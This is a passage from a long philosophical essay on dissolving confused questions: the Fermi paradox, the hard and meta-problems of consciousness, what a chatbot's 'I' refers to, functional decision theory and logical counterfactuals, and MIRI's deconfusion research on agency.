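| published estimates, recombined at random | 30% | 10% |
| their own ranges | 52% | 38% |
| their own ranges, given that nobody has detected aliens | 53% to 99.6% | 39% to 85% |

The last row gives ranges because the result depends on the evidence used. The failure to detect signals from nearby stars changes the figures by only a few percentage points, while the absence of any civilisation that has spread across the galaxy changes them much more.

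The paradox was a conflict between a confident expectation and what astronomers see. If the expectation was never justified, there is no conflict, and one can show this without knowing how Fermi reasoned. Sandberg and colleagues say that people have stayed puzzled largely because they use single estimates, but they offer no evidence about what those people were thinking. The Drake equation can't have misled Fermi, since Frank Drake didn't write it until 1961, although Fermi may have reasoned similarly. The work is therefore unfinished by Yudkowsky's standard. But it's hard to see what psychology would add, because anyone who follows the example with nine probabilities can see the mistake.

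"Where are they?" also remains an ordinary question with an answer, unlike the question about the tree. The puzzle has gone only because people know so little about how life begins. If biologists showed that life starts easily on most suitable planets, much of the puzzle could come back. For now, nobody needs a special explanation of the silence. *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Berezin, 2018) offers one that predicts a future for humanity worse than extinction. The calculation removes the main reason for believing such explanations, though it doesn't refute them.

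### Why do people say that consciousness is hard to explain?

The philosopher David Chalmers named the hard problem of consciousness, the problem of why physical processes in the brain come with experience at all. Even if a neuroscientist explained how your brain detects a burn, pulls your hand away and makes you shout, it would still seem sensible to ask why the burn hurts.

Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, asks why some people say they can't see how consciousness could be physical, and why others say they can imagine a "zombie", a creature physically identical to a person but with no experience. He calls the task of explaining these reports the meta-problem. Yudkowsky recommended the same substitution for free will. Chalmers thinks scientists could in principle explain the reports as they explain other behaviour, by finding a mechanism. He knew of no experiments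 on whether ordinary people find zombies conceivable, so in 2018 there was much less evidence about this puzzle than about the puzzle of free will.

Illusionists think that explaining the reports would be enough. *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (Frankish, 2016) compares consciousness to an apparent case of telekinesis. One could believe in the power and revise physics, try to explain it with known forces, or, as Frankish recommends, look for the trick. He thinks the brain represents its own sensory states in a simplified and distorted way, which makes them seem to have indescribable private qualities. Daniel Dennett made the idea familiar by comparing consciousness to a computer's desktop, where icons let you move files around even though nothing inside the machine looks like a folder.

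Such an illusion might arise in the loading dock robot. Suppose its camera image goes through thousands of calculations, but the part of the program that answers questions about the robot's own state receives only the result, "red". Asked about red, the robot could truthfully report that red has no parts as far as it can tell, that it knows red directly, and that the circuit diagram doesn't mention it. An engineer could explain the whole report. Frankish (2016), in *Not Disillusioned*, admits that illusionists have so far offered only vague sketches of how the illusion arises in people. In *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz tries to be more specific. He attributes the puzzlement to a particular way of processing sensory input, and argues that agents who used it would be puzzled even in a purely physical world.

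If an explanation like this succeeds without mentioning consciousness, an illusionist could argue that people have no good reason to believe in consciousness, just as the desert traveller has no good reason to believe in the lake. Chalmers replies that an explanation can include something without mentioning it by name. A physicist could explain your belief that there is a table in front of you by describing only particles, but some of those particles make up the table. Perhaps conscious experience is likewise part of the brain process that the explanation describes. He also thinks that people are directly acquainted with their own experience, and that this justifies their beliefs about it, whatever caused those beliefs.

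He admits that he is still uneasy, because if the mechanism could have produced the same reports without consciousness, it seems lucky that they are true. Yudkowsky had made this objection in 2008 to philosophers who think consciousness has no physical effects. On their view, he wrote, the physical Chalmers writes papers about consciousness for no valid reason, and the papers are correct only by "a separate and additional miracle".

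Chalmers also argues that only an extreme form of illusionism could dissolve the hard problem. Many philosophers hold the weaker view that experience lacks some property it seems to have, such as being non-physical. This leaves the problem in place, because one can ask why a burn hurts without assuming the pain is non-physical. To dissolve it, an illusionist has to say that nobody feels pain, at least in the sense in which feeling pain is an experience. Chalmers thinks this is obviously false. He grants that illusionism predicts he would say so, but replies that his evidence is the pain, not his conviction that he feels it.

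Some critics go further and call the view self-defeating, presumably because an illusion is itself an experience. Philip Goff is inclined to agree with them in *Is Realism about Consciousness Compatible with a Scientifically Respectable World View?* Chalmers defends illusionists on this point, since an illusion could be just a false judgement. An illusionist quoted in *Phenomenal Consciousness* tries to make the view less shocking by saying people do have feelings in the everyday sense and need only give up philosophers' notions about them. But Chalmers thinks the everyday sense already includes the hurting, and if he is right, this reply doesn't help.

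The disagreement may partly reflect how different people think about their own minds. Rafael Harth suggests in *Why it's so hard to talk about Consciousness* (2023) that intuitions about consciousness fall into two clusters, and that people in one have trouble making themselves understood to people in the other. People in the first cluster believe they have internal representations and can't tell what more they are supposed to have, while people in the second find it obvious that there is something more. An explanation of reports of consciousness might satisfy the first group, who weren't very puzzled to begin with, and seem irrelevant to the second.

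Even Frankish doesn't expect illusionism to satisfy Yudkowsky's test. He compares the illusion of consciousness to a visual illusion, which persists after you learn how it works, although he thinks meditation or hypnosis might partly dispel it. If he is right, illusionism could be true and still fail the test, because somebody could understand and believe the correct explanation and still feel that it had left out the pain.

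Building a machine that is puzzled about consciousness might not settle the matter either, because the result could support opposing views. A participant in a LessWrong discussion, *my intellectual journey to solve the hard problem of consciousness*, thought that if AI systems reinvented the hard problem without having been told about it, this would solve the meta-problem and so dissolve the hard one. But Chalmers had argued in 1987 that almost any intelligent machine would be puzzled about consciousness, and concluded that a convincing theory would have to count such machines as conscious. Chalmers now thinks neither side has a satisfactory answer, and that finding one will take major new ideas. White (2020), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, doubts that work on the meta-problem will help at all.

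### What does a language model mean by "I"?

Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London and Google DeepMind, thinks both sides start from a mistaken picture of consciousness as something private that might be hidden inside another creature. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) uses Wittgenstein's remarks on private language to argue against this picture. If a word named a sensation that only one person could ever know about, nobody else could tell whether they were using it correctly, and it would have no role in a shared language. Words such as "pain" have meaning because people can connect them with what they see others do. Shanahan wants people to stop asking about the hidden thing, but he doesn't conclude that consciousness is an illusion.

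His example is the octopus. In 2022 the British Parliament passed a law that recognised octopuses as sentient, after a report found with high confidence that they met seven of eight criteria concerning behaviour and the nervous system. Divers had also spent years watching octopuses explore new objects and throw things at one another. People changed how they spoke about octopuses because of what they could observe, without needing direct access to an octopus's experience.

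Shanahan generalises from this, arguing that people learned to talk about consciousness by living with one another among the same objects, so it makes sense to ask whether something is conscious only if we could, at least in principle, meet it in a shared world. In his view, a chatbot that only exchanges text isn't a candidate, because it has no body and no place in that world. A robot controlled by a language model could be a candidate, and so could a character in a virtual world that users can enter. He thinks that if nobody could ever make sense of an alien's behaviour, there would be no hidden fact about whether it was conscious.

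Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, asks what a chatbot's "I" could refer to. It might be the trained model, the program running in a data centre, the copy serving one user, or a single conversation. If a chatbot says "I am still learning", it can't mean only the current conversation, because the conversation won't change the model until later, if at all. But if it says it was speaking figuratively when it called itself happy, and the user objects that it claimed real happiness in another window, it can reasonably deny having said so. In that case, "I" refers to one conversation. Shanahan thinks that people needn't choose between these uses, and that there is no ultimately right answer about which is the chatbot's self. He limits this to systems like those of early 2024, which lacked the memory between conversations that many later ones have.

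His treatment of "I" works about as well as Alexander's treatment of disease. Anyone can list the things "I" might refer to and say which one a sentence is about, and the list seems complete. His treatment of consciousness is more controversial. Chalmers, as Shanahan notes, thinks there could be conscious beings that think but have never been able to sense anything, which might include a chatbot. The neuroscientist Anil Seth connects consciousness with being a living thing that has to keep itself alive, which would count against a chatbot. Neither thinks the answer depends on how people come to talk about consciousness.

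Shanahan's view also has difficulty explaining how everyone could be mistaken. If everyone had once agreed that octopuses feel nothing, most people would now say that everyone had been wrong and the octopuses had been suffering all along. Shanahan replies that saying truth is more than a way of using words is itself part of how people use the word "true". But he thinks that where people have reached agreement, there is nothing more to the truth than that agreement. This seems too weak for someone who worries that people will agree on a cruel answer because it is convenient. Shanahan also describes the silence he hopes to reach about such questions as fragile, since people easily go back to imagining a hidden inner life.

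### Why is pain harder to deal with than obesity?

People can decide how to treat Sandy without deciding whether obesity is a disease. Once they know whether surgery would help her, how dangerous it is and whether she wants it, whether obesity counts as a disease no longer affects the decision. A vet about to operate on an octopus can also ask easier questions, such as whether octopuses protect their wounds or learn to avoid whatever injured them. But the vet asks these to help find out whether the operation will hurt, so they don't replace the original question.

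The British report on octopuses has the same feature. It offered its criteria as *evidence* of sentience, whereas Alexander's six features aren't evidence of some further thing called disease. Shanahan could reply that the criteria are people's grounds for using the word "sentient", which would make the two cases alike. Someone with toothache will find this hard to accept, because they know it hurts without applying any criteria.

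## How did the dissolution of free will lead to a theory of decisions?

In Yudkowsky's account of "could", a program making a decision assumes that its output is first one action and then another, as the robot on the loading dock does with DROP and RAMP. Whether the assumption is about the program's output or the robot's movements makes little difference there, because the output affects only the robot's wheels. The distinction matters a great deal when something else depends on the same output, and Yudkowsky based a theory of rational choice on such cases.

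Yudkowsky already had timeless decision theory in mind when he wrote his posts on free will, so it didn't simply grow out of them. In his 2009 post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he calls it the "hidden background" to his claim that upbringing determines which person makes a decision, while the decision itself is up to that person. He adds that anyone who works through the free will posts and then states the theory explicitly will have dissolved the question of free will, without "a sense of lingering questions". But the theory raises the question of what it means to suppose that a program returned something it didn't.

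### Two calculators

Suppose two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, are about to multiply 123 by 456. You know exactly how both are built and which keys were pressed, but you haven't done the multiplication. If you then learn that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, you can conclude that the one on Venus does too, even if light hasn't had time to travel between them.

Standard causal diagrams, which Judea Pearl developed, can't represent this inference. They imply that once you know the complete starting states of two separate machines, watching one tells you nothing more about the other. Here, watching one does tell you about the other, because you hadn't worked out the multiplication. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node to the diagram for the result of 123 × 456, with an arrow to each display.

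He then treats decisions the same way, because a decision procedure, which takes in beliefs and goals and returns an action, is also a calculation. Its result may matter in more than one place. If an identical robot on the next dock runs the same program on the same sensor readings, then supposing that the output is DROP should mean supposing it for both robots. The post sums up the theory as "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement".

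Yudkowsky worked this out at length in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). He and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, gave it a more general form in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). This theory, usually called FDT, has since replaced the earlier version.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem that best shows what the theory is for, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You are standing in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already set the contents of box B and can no longer change them. She put the million in if she predicted that you would take only box B, and left it empty if she predicted that you would take both.

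| Choice | If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| take only box B | $1,000,000 (probability 0.99) | $0 (probability 0.01) | $990,000 |
| take both boxes | $1,001,000 (probability 0.01) | $1,000 (probability 0.99) | $11,000 |

These figures assume that the prediction depends on the choice. On that assumption, taking only box B pays more on average if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, which is barely better than chance.

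Causal decision theorists reject the assumption. They think you should compare actions by what they cause, and nothing you do now can change what somebody put in box B yesterday. If p is the probability that box B is full, taking only box B is worth p × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more, so it is better whatever p is. A friend who could see into box B would want you to take both boxes whether she saw a million dollars or nothing.

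This argument changes the choice while holding the prediction fixed, which Yudkowsky and Soares refuse to do. The predictor predicted your choice by working out what your decision procedure would return, so she is like the second calculator. They compare the causal theorist to someone who imagines a working calculator showing 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. An agent that follows FDT supposes that its procedure returns "take both" and that the prediction matches, which gives the figures in the table. It therefore takes only box B. It doesn't believe that its choice sends a signal into the past, just as the calculator on Mars doesn't send one to Venus.

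There is an older theory that also recommends taking only box B. Evidential decision theorists say you should do whatever you would be most pleased to learn you had done. Yudkowsky uses a made-up example to show where this goes wrong. Of people who chew gum, 90% die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10% of those who don't. But the cause is a gene that leads to both abscesses and gum-chewing, and the gum itself gives some protection. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of the others die, while among people without it the figures are 8% and 11%. Learning that you chew gum would be bad news, so the evidential theory seems to tell you to avoid it, although it would do you good. (Some evidential theorists reply that if you notice a craving for gum, you already have the bad news, and chewing adds none.)

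| Theory | What the agent supposes | What changes with the supposition | Newcomb's problem | Gum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| evidential | it learns that it did A | everything correlated with doing A | only box B | avoids it |
| causal | its body does A | whatever the action causes | both boxes | chews it |
| functional | its decision procedure returns A | whatever depends on what the procedure returns | only box B | chews it |

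The last two theories each recommend the action a with the highest expected value V after an intervention, which means setting one variable in a diagram by hand and recalculating everything downstream of it. Causal decision theory maximises E(V | do(act = a)), and FDT maximises E(V | do(output of this procedure = a)). An arrow runs from the procedure's output to the predictor but not to the gene, because only the predictor works out what somebody will decide.

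Causal theorists say they leave with less money because the predictor rewards irrational people, and that a rational person can't help being in that situation. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor cares only about which boxes people take, not how they decide, and that anyone can take one box.

They also argue that the causal theory fails even when no one is rewarding anything. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. Death never errs about where people will be, so the man will die whether he stays or flees to Aleppo. But the causal theory treats Death's appointment as fixed when he considers changing cities, so he weighs his options as if he had at least an even chance of surviving. Suppose someone offers him, for $1, a random coin that even Death can't predict. Using it to pick a city would actually give him a 50% chance of a life he values at $1,000,000,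 yet by the causal theory the coin isn't worth $1. This looks like a serious fault in the causal theory, though it doesn't follow that FDT is right.

### Refusing to pay with the letter in hand

Few academics have adopted FDT. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected it. He published his report as *On Functional Decision Theory* to explain why the theory has trouble gaining acceptance in academic philosophy and, separately, why he thinks it is wrong.

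The theory's advice is hardest to accept when the agent already knows what the predictor did. Soares and Benja Fallenstein described such a case in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). A blackmailer has written a program that will publish a secret, costing her victim $1,000,000, unless the victim sends her $1,000. Publication would hurt the blackmailer too, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Suppose there is a 0.09% chance that she wrongly expects payment from someone who would refuse. People who would pay always get blackmailed and lose $1,000. People who would refuse get blackmailed only by mistake and lose $900 on average, so FDT recommends refusing. (If the chance of a mistake were above 0.1%, it would recommend paying.)

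In rare cases, a victim who would refuse to pay receives the letter anyway. The program is already running, so she will lose either $1,000 or $1,000,000. Under FDT, she should refuse and lose the million, even though she knows the blackmailer has made a mistake. A critic will say that a theory of rational choice should help her with the situation she is in, and that the rarity of such cases doesn't help her.

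Yudkowsky and Soares admit that such conclusions are odd, but they think other cases support them. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, the passenger has nothing to gain by paying, so someone who follows the causal theory wouldn't pay. They therefore can't honestly promise to, and probably die in the desert. Many people think it is rational to pay, though here too the benefit came from a prediction that can no longer change. And a causal decision theorist who expected to meet blackmailers would buy a device that forced them to refuse the blackmailers' demands. A follower of FDT would refuse without needing the device.

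This shows that refusing is the better policy. A causal theorist can agree and still think that paying is the better act once the letter has arrived. To evaluate paying, the causal theorist supposes that only the victim's physical act changes, and holds the past fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that her decision procedure returns "pay", in which case blackmailers would have been sending her letters all along.

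It's hard to see what could show which of these suppositions is correct. Yudkowsky points out that each theory correctly predicts the result of the action the agent actually takes, so they disagree only about actions the agent doesn't take. Each side can propose an experiment that supports it. Yudkowsky would have the causal theorist take only box B once, out of curiosity, and find it full. The causal theorist would have some outside force, unknown to the predictor, press the button for taking only box B, and would find the box empty. The engineer ran the second experiment on the loading dock by sending DROP to the motors by hand. A causal theorist could therefore accept the whole account of "could" as reachability without accepting FDT.

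Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the objection that FDT's supposition is worse than the causal theorist's because nobody can control what a mathematical function returns. They argue that a causal theorist in a deterministic world has the same difficulty, since only one physical action will ever happen there and the theorist also has to imagine others. So if determinism doesn't stop people from controlling their actions, the fixed output alone is not enough reason to reject FDT.

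### When the supposition is a contradiction

If the program on the dock returns RAMP for these sensor readings, then "it returns DROP" contradicts the code, much as "6288 + 1048 = 3159" contradicts arithmetic. Yudkowsky accepts this. While deciding, an agent imagines several worlds, all but one of which are logically impossible, and it doesn't know which one is possible until it has decided. He calls this a "strange singularity" at the heart of decision theory, and thinks it is also the source of the confusion about free will.

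Philosophers use the term "counterpossible" for a claim about what would follow from a logical impossibility, and researchers at MIRI speak of "logical counterfactuals". Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's main drawback compared with causal decision theory is that there is no satisfactory account of these counterfactuals. They think the difficulty is technical, since mathematicians can reason about what would follow from an unproved conjecture even though it may turn out to be contradictory. For now, they assume that someone gives the agent a diagram showing what depends on the output of its procedure. They don't know how to derive such a diagram from observation.

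An agent's ignorance of its own decision protects it only until it works the decision out. In ordinary logic, an "if ... then" statement is true whenever the "if" part is false. So if the robot takes the ramp, "if the program returns DROP, the robot finds a million parcels" and "if the program returns DROP, the robot explodes" are both true. An agent that judges its options by proving such statements can reject an obviously good option.

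*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows this with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants only money. It knows its own code and the code of its world, which pays out whatever the agent takes. It spends a long time searching for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

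If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the 5, although one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the 10. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose there is a proof of S. The agent will find it, see that 5 is more than 0, and take the 5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It doesn't take the 10, so the second half has a false "if" part and is true as well.
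4. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true. The agent can prove this much, because it knows its own code.
5. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that whenever one can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", one can also prove S. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that", this is □(□S → S) → □S.
6. So there is a proof of S. The agent finds it and takes the 5.

Every step of the proof is valid, and the agent never believes anything false. It concludes that if it takes the 10, it gets nothing, which is true in formal logic because it never takes the 10. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof spurious. Thinking longer doesn't help the agent, and it never finds out what taking the 10 would actually bring.

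The obvious repairs only partly help. One is to have the agent search for proofs of what its options are worth, shortest first, and act on the first it finds. It will then take the 10 here, because it's very easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value. But when the world is harder to predict, legitimate proofs get longer while spurious ones stay about the same length, so the agent may find a spurious one first.

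An agent can also reason badly when it is uncertain of what it will do, as every real machine is. Suppose an agent nearly always takes the left path, and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It can then consider going right without contradiction, but it imagines doing so with damaged circuits and all the other trouble the damage would cause. If it goes left for that reason, it has still made a mistake.

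A third fix is to make the agent try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. It would soon learn what a $10 bill is worth. But suppose it applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. An occasional random theft might not hurt its chances, since the interviewer might be unable to predict it or might dismiss it as an anomaly. But the interviewer wouldn't hire an agent that stole habitually. The agent would therefore draw the wrong conclusion from its experiments about what happens if it decides to steal.

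People who write about such problems can easily see the right answer. Demski and Garrabrant think this is because the writers stand outside the problem. The writers describe it first and then plug different agents into it, so they have already divided the world into an agent and everything else. Alexei, one of Demski and Garrabrant's two characters, is also on the outside. He plays a video game and can treat it as a function that turns button presses into pictures. Emmy, the other character, lives inside the world she is trying to affect. Her choice of action is itself a fact about that world, and she can't try out other actions the way Alexei tries other buttons.

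The robot on the loading dock is like Alexei. Its engineer programmed in the rules for where DROP and RAMP lead, so it never has to work out what would be true if its own program returned something else. Yudkowsky's account of "could" explains why several actions seem open to a planner that already has such rules, but not how a planner that is part of the world it reasons about could work out the rules itself.

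This counts against his claim that stating the theory leaves no lingering questions, though it doesn't refute his explanation of why people feel free. Demski and Garrabrant consider dissolving this question too, by saying that there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and that agents just make such things up. They answer that this "doesn't dissolve the mystery". People take the $10 without difficulty, even when they know in advance that they will, so they must be doing something that works. But every attempt to write it down as a formal procedure had run into this kind of trouble.

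### Taking choice as given

Jessica Taylor, who used to work at MIRI, thinks logical counterfactuals can never work, because anyone who reasons long enough about a contradictory world will run into the contradiction. In *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, she imagines a robot that learns that its source code is A, feels that it could do X or Y, and does X. Later it runs A on the same observations and gets X, as it must. To say it could have done Y, the robot seems to need a world in which A returns Y, but no such world exists.

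Taylor's first alternative is that there is no fact about what would have happened. On this view, the robot was merely uncertain before it acted and is no longer uncertain afterwards. Taylor had held this view, but an agent that relies on it is open to spurious proofs. Agents that know different amounts will also disagree about whether a third agent chose well.

She came to prefer the alternative that the code would have been different. If the robot had done Y, it would have discovered that its code was B. This world contains no contradiction, though its history must also differ, since the programmers must have written B. This view also makes the spurious proof harmless, because the proof shows only what an agent running a particular program does. An agent that supposes it takes the 10 is supposing that it runs some other program.

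In the comments, Demski asked Taylor to imagine an agent that has learned over a lifetime that going left pays $10 and going right pays $5. A program that still went right would probably exist only in a very different world, perhaps one where going right pays $100. The agent might then go right because of rewards in a world it doesn't live in. Taylor answered that it is even stranger to imagine a program known to maximise its winnings returning the worse option. She admitted that her theory wasn't worked out. Demski came to find the theory more plausible but still expected it to fail in this way. His objection seems strong, because an agent's suppositions need to be relevant to its actual circumstances, and they can be consistent without being relevant.

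Elsewhere Taylor argues that a theory of decisions has to start from the agent's ability to choose. Without that assumption, one could still give each action a score, but nothing would count as picking an action because of its score. An agent that believes "I will do A" can make the belief false by doing something else, so it can't treat the statement as a law of nature. She also argues that scientific theories disagree only if some experiment would tell them apart, and that finding and running such an experiment involves choosing. She then tries to show that an agent can believe all this and also that it is a physical computer. Yudkowsky does the reverse, taking the physics for granted and explaining choice.

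Chris Leong, who has also written about counterfactuals on LessWrong, replied to Taylor that science only needs statements such as "if I ran this experiment and got this result, the theory would be false". A determinist can accept these statements because they don't imply that I *could* run the experiment. Another commenter argued more simply that people can compare imaginary possibilities even if only one possibility is real. Both replies seem right, and they are close to Yudkowsky's own view that possibility is part of the mind's map of the world.

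Leong thinks of counterfactuals as a tool and doesn't expect anyone to discover what they really are. A decision problem with only one option is trivial, so reasoning about a decision requires adding at least one option that won't happen. One way to add options is to erase information about what the agent will do until more than one option is consistent with the rest. Leong thinks there are several reasonable ways, and that social convention partly determines which of them people accept. Someone could also construct a logic in which it makes sense to pretend that 1 + 1 = 3, but this wouldn't show that there is a fact about what arithmetic would be like if 1 + 1 were 3.

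Leong at first tended to see the five-and-ten problem as a side effect of one shortcut, using the logician's "if" instead of the "if" of ordinary supposition so that a program can search for proofs. Taylor pointed out that the problem also arises in the evidential theory. If an agent is certain that it will take the 5, the probability of its taking the 10 is zero, and the formula for what the 10 is worth divides zero by zero. Leong granted that the problem was broader than he had realised, but still thought it was hard only for certain kinds of system.

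Yudkowsky's view is closer to Leong's than his talk of impossible worlds suggests. He writes that since nobody can observe or test counterfactuals, one should pick whichever rule for them brings rewarding outcomes, and Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent's hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper. But finding the most rewarding rule requires asking what would happen if an agent used each one, which is another question about counterfactuals. Leong accepts this circularity. An engineer can get around it by running several programs on the same problem and comparing what they win, but Emmy would have to make that comparison while being one of the programs.

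## What did alignment researchers come to expect of progress on agency?

Alignment researchers often talk about agents, systems that act in pursuit of goals. But an engineer can't use that definition to determine whether a particular neural network contains an agent, or to find out what its goals are. Yudkowsky thought people could clear up such concepts as he had cleared up free will. On Arbital he calls this approach "executable philosophy" because the concepts have to be precise enough to use in a program that a computer can execute, and because people have to execute the work, in the business sense, within years or decades rather than centuries.

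Free will is his main example there, so his posts on free will clearly influenced his ideas about alignment research. It is less clear how far other researchers followed him.

### What the method promises

Yudkowsky thinks any confusing question, such as whether we have free will, can be turned into a question about people's thinking that is certain to have an answer. For example, there must be a reason people hesitate to call a bacterium an agent but don't hesitate with a cat, even if there is no answer to whether the bacterium is one.

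With free will, Yudkowsky only set out to explain a confusion. Somebody building an AI usually needs a different kind of answer, because even a perfect explanation of why people find agency confusing might not help an engineer identify the goals of a neural network. Yudkowsky also recommends replacing "What is goodness made out of?" with "What algorithm would compute goodness?" For agency, the corresponding algorithm would take a description of a physical system and list the agents in it. Such an algorithm might not exist. People's hesitation over whether bacteria are agents has causes, but agents themselves may have too little in common for any program to pick them out.

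He expects the work to end when the issue stops being confusing, not when somebody argues persuasively for a position. A researcher who has argued well for a definition of "agent" but still feels uneasy about whether a company is one should therefore keep going. As with free will, feeling confused is a stronger reason to continue than feeling clear is to stop, since plenty of engineers train AI agents without finding the word "agent" puzzling.

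Yudkowsky's strictest requirement is that the terms "compile", as code does when a computer can turn it into a working program. He imagines a twenty-page paper that explains what makes a chess move good by saying which moves are better than others. Its author is no closer to a program that plays chess, because nobody has said how to compute "better". By this standard, defining an agent as something that acts on its goals achieves little until someone can compute what counts as a goal. Yudkowsky also warns against the opposite mistake of finding one feature that can be computed, such as control of the centre of the board, and treating it as everything that makes a move good.

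He also doesn't think the age of a problem should put anyone off, because he believes any question that looks impossible must mark a place where people are thinking badly. He admits that finding the mistake may take a long time. He thinks academic philosophers make slow progress partly because they can keep writing papers about a problem while it is unsolved, and partly because they haven't learned to tell which concepts could be turned into a working program. A commenter on Arbital asked what was wrong with defining terms and weighing arguments, and how anyone would translate "Are there unverifiable truths?" into a question about AI.

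Yudkowsky is right that an old problem may be solvable, but its age is still some evidence that it's hard. He can reply that few of the people who failed to solve it knew how to program. That reply gets weaker whenever people who can program spend years on agency without solving it.

### What MIRI counted as progress

In 2018 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, called its aim "deconfusion", meaning making it possible to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. He thought he was still confused himself, because he would have had to choose his words carefully if pressed on what he meant by "optimization", or by "aiming" an AI at a task.

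Soares's list of MIRI's past successes includes timeless and functional decision theory, as well as logical induction, a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Logical induction excited him because a few years earlier nobody at MIRI could have written down a theory that did this, even in principle. He added that machine learning researchers weren't using these theories and weren't supposed to. His requirement is looser than Yudkowsky's because it admits theories that mathematicians can state exactly but that engineers had no use for in the systems they were building.

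Soares expected such work to look unimpressive for a long time. He compared it to that of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. The comparison may be apt, but until someone condenses the work in this way, outsiders have little way to tell whether a researcher is making progress or is merely confused. MIRI made progress harder to judge in 2018 when it decided to keep most of its new results private, partly because it feared that better concepts would also help people build more powerful AI.

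Soares's example of a confusion that people have cleared up is infinity, not free will. As a child, he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and he later learned concepts that removed the puzzle. His idea strongly resembles *Dissolving the Question*, and he worked closely with Yudkowsky, but in the 2018 statement he doesn't trace the idea to the free will posts. One of the researchers he mentored connects the two more directly.

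### Asher and the cliff

Thomas Kwa worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023. He describes that year in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), a LessWrong dialogue that several of his teammates joined. Bird Concept and Raemon are his interviewers' user names. The team started with Kwa, Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett, and three others joined later. Soares mentored them for about four hours a day, one week in every six.

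They began by trying to characterise the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI's abilities may carry over to new situations better than its alignment does. They gradually moved towards studying idealised minds that choose actions for their consequences. They usually examined an approach for a few days to a few months, then abandoned it because they decided it was intractable or not what they wanted.

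Kwa says a big part of Soares's method was to find conflicting intuitions that something is possible and that it's impossible, then examine concrete cases and try to prove theorems until the conflict was resolved. Kwa had heard that researchers at CHAI, an AI safety centre at Berkeley, once did something similar. Theorems showed that you can't work out what people want from their behaviour alone, yet in practice you can get a good idea by watching them. The Berkeley researchers soon moved on to ordinary computer science and experiments, which Kwa's team never did.

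The team practised on free will, which Kwa calls "apparently an ancient rationalist tradition". In their example, Asher drives past a cliff on the way to work and feels able to swerve off it, but doesn't. If the universe is deterministic, it seems that Asher couldn't have swerved. To Kwa, this looked like a confusion about the word "could" rather than an exciting conflict.

In a comment under the dialogue, Kwa wrote that he thought he was supposed to hold on to both intuitions instead, that Asher could swerve and that Asher couldn't, for long enough to work out what each assumes, arrive at Yudkowsky's position on free will, "and then go invent FDT". He thought that anybody who only distinguishes two senses of "could" might as well be arguing about whether a taco is a sandwich. In one sense, "could" means that Asher feels able to swerve, and in the other, that Asher will swerve if you run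 the universe forward. Asher could then swerve in the first sense and couldn't in the second, which seems to leave nothing to discuss.

Someone who stopped at Kwa's definitions, which mention a feeling and a prediction, wouldn't learn what the feeling is about. In Yudkowsky's account, the feeling comes from a planner that supposes it will output one action, then supposes it will output another. FDT is meant to answer the question of what else would be different under each supposition. A reply to Kwa made part of this point by suggesting a third "could", for what Asher could have done counterfactually.

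So free will directly influenced how some people at MIRI practised research, but it's much less clear that the method produces new theories. Yudkowsky already had timeless decision theory in mind when he wrote about free will, so he didn't take the route that Kwa describes. Kwa wasn't sure how such theories had developed, but guessed that they came from a different conflict, between a principle that tells people to take both of Newcomb's boxes and the fact that people who follow it predictably end up poorer. The exercise about Asher also has a known answer. Kwa found that the hardest part was having the conflicting intuitions in the first place, and for agency nobody could tell him which ones to look for.

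### The lack of concrete problems

By March 2023 Kwa had concluded that the project wasn't producing enough concrete problems, and he cut his hours to a quarter. He asked Soares what else might be worth doing, and they came up with two ideas. One was to resolve ambiguous pronouns with a program whose workings people could inspect, and the other was to study how neural networks imitate a style. Kwa worked on these on and off for a few months without much progress, then learned that Soares had never been very excited about either.

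Soares remembered it differently. Kwa had kept asking whether he could learn the abstract skills by studying the weights of a small language model, and Soares had answered that it would be nice if he could. Soares said that if he had seen a way to solve alignment with experiments like that, he would have been doing them himself. He added that he had been reluctant to give the team much time and had agreed to mentor them only intermittently.

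Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, found Kwa's complaint odd, because much of the skill they were trying to learn was turning vague confusion into concrete problems. He wrote that he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life, and gave an example. An agent describes its goal in terms of its picture of the world, so a better picture might change what the goal means. Gillen wanted the simplest agent that could improve its beliefs without changing the meaning of its goal.

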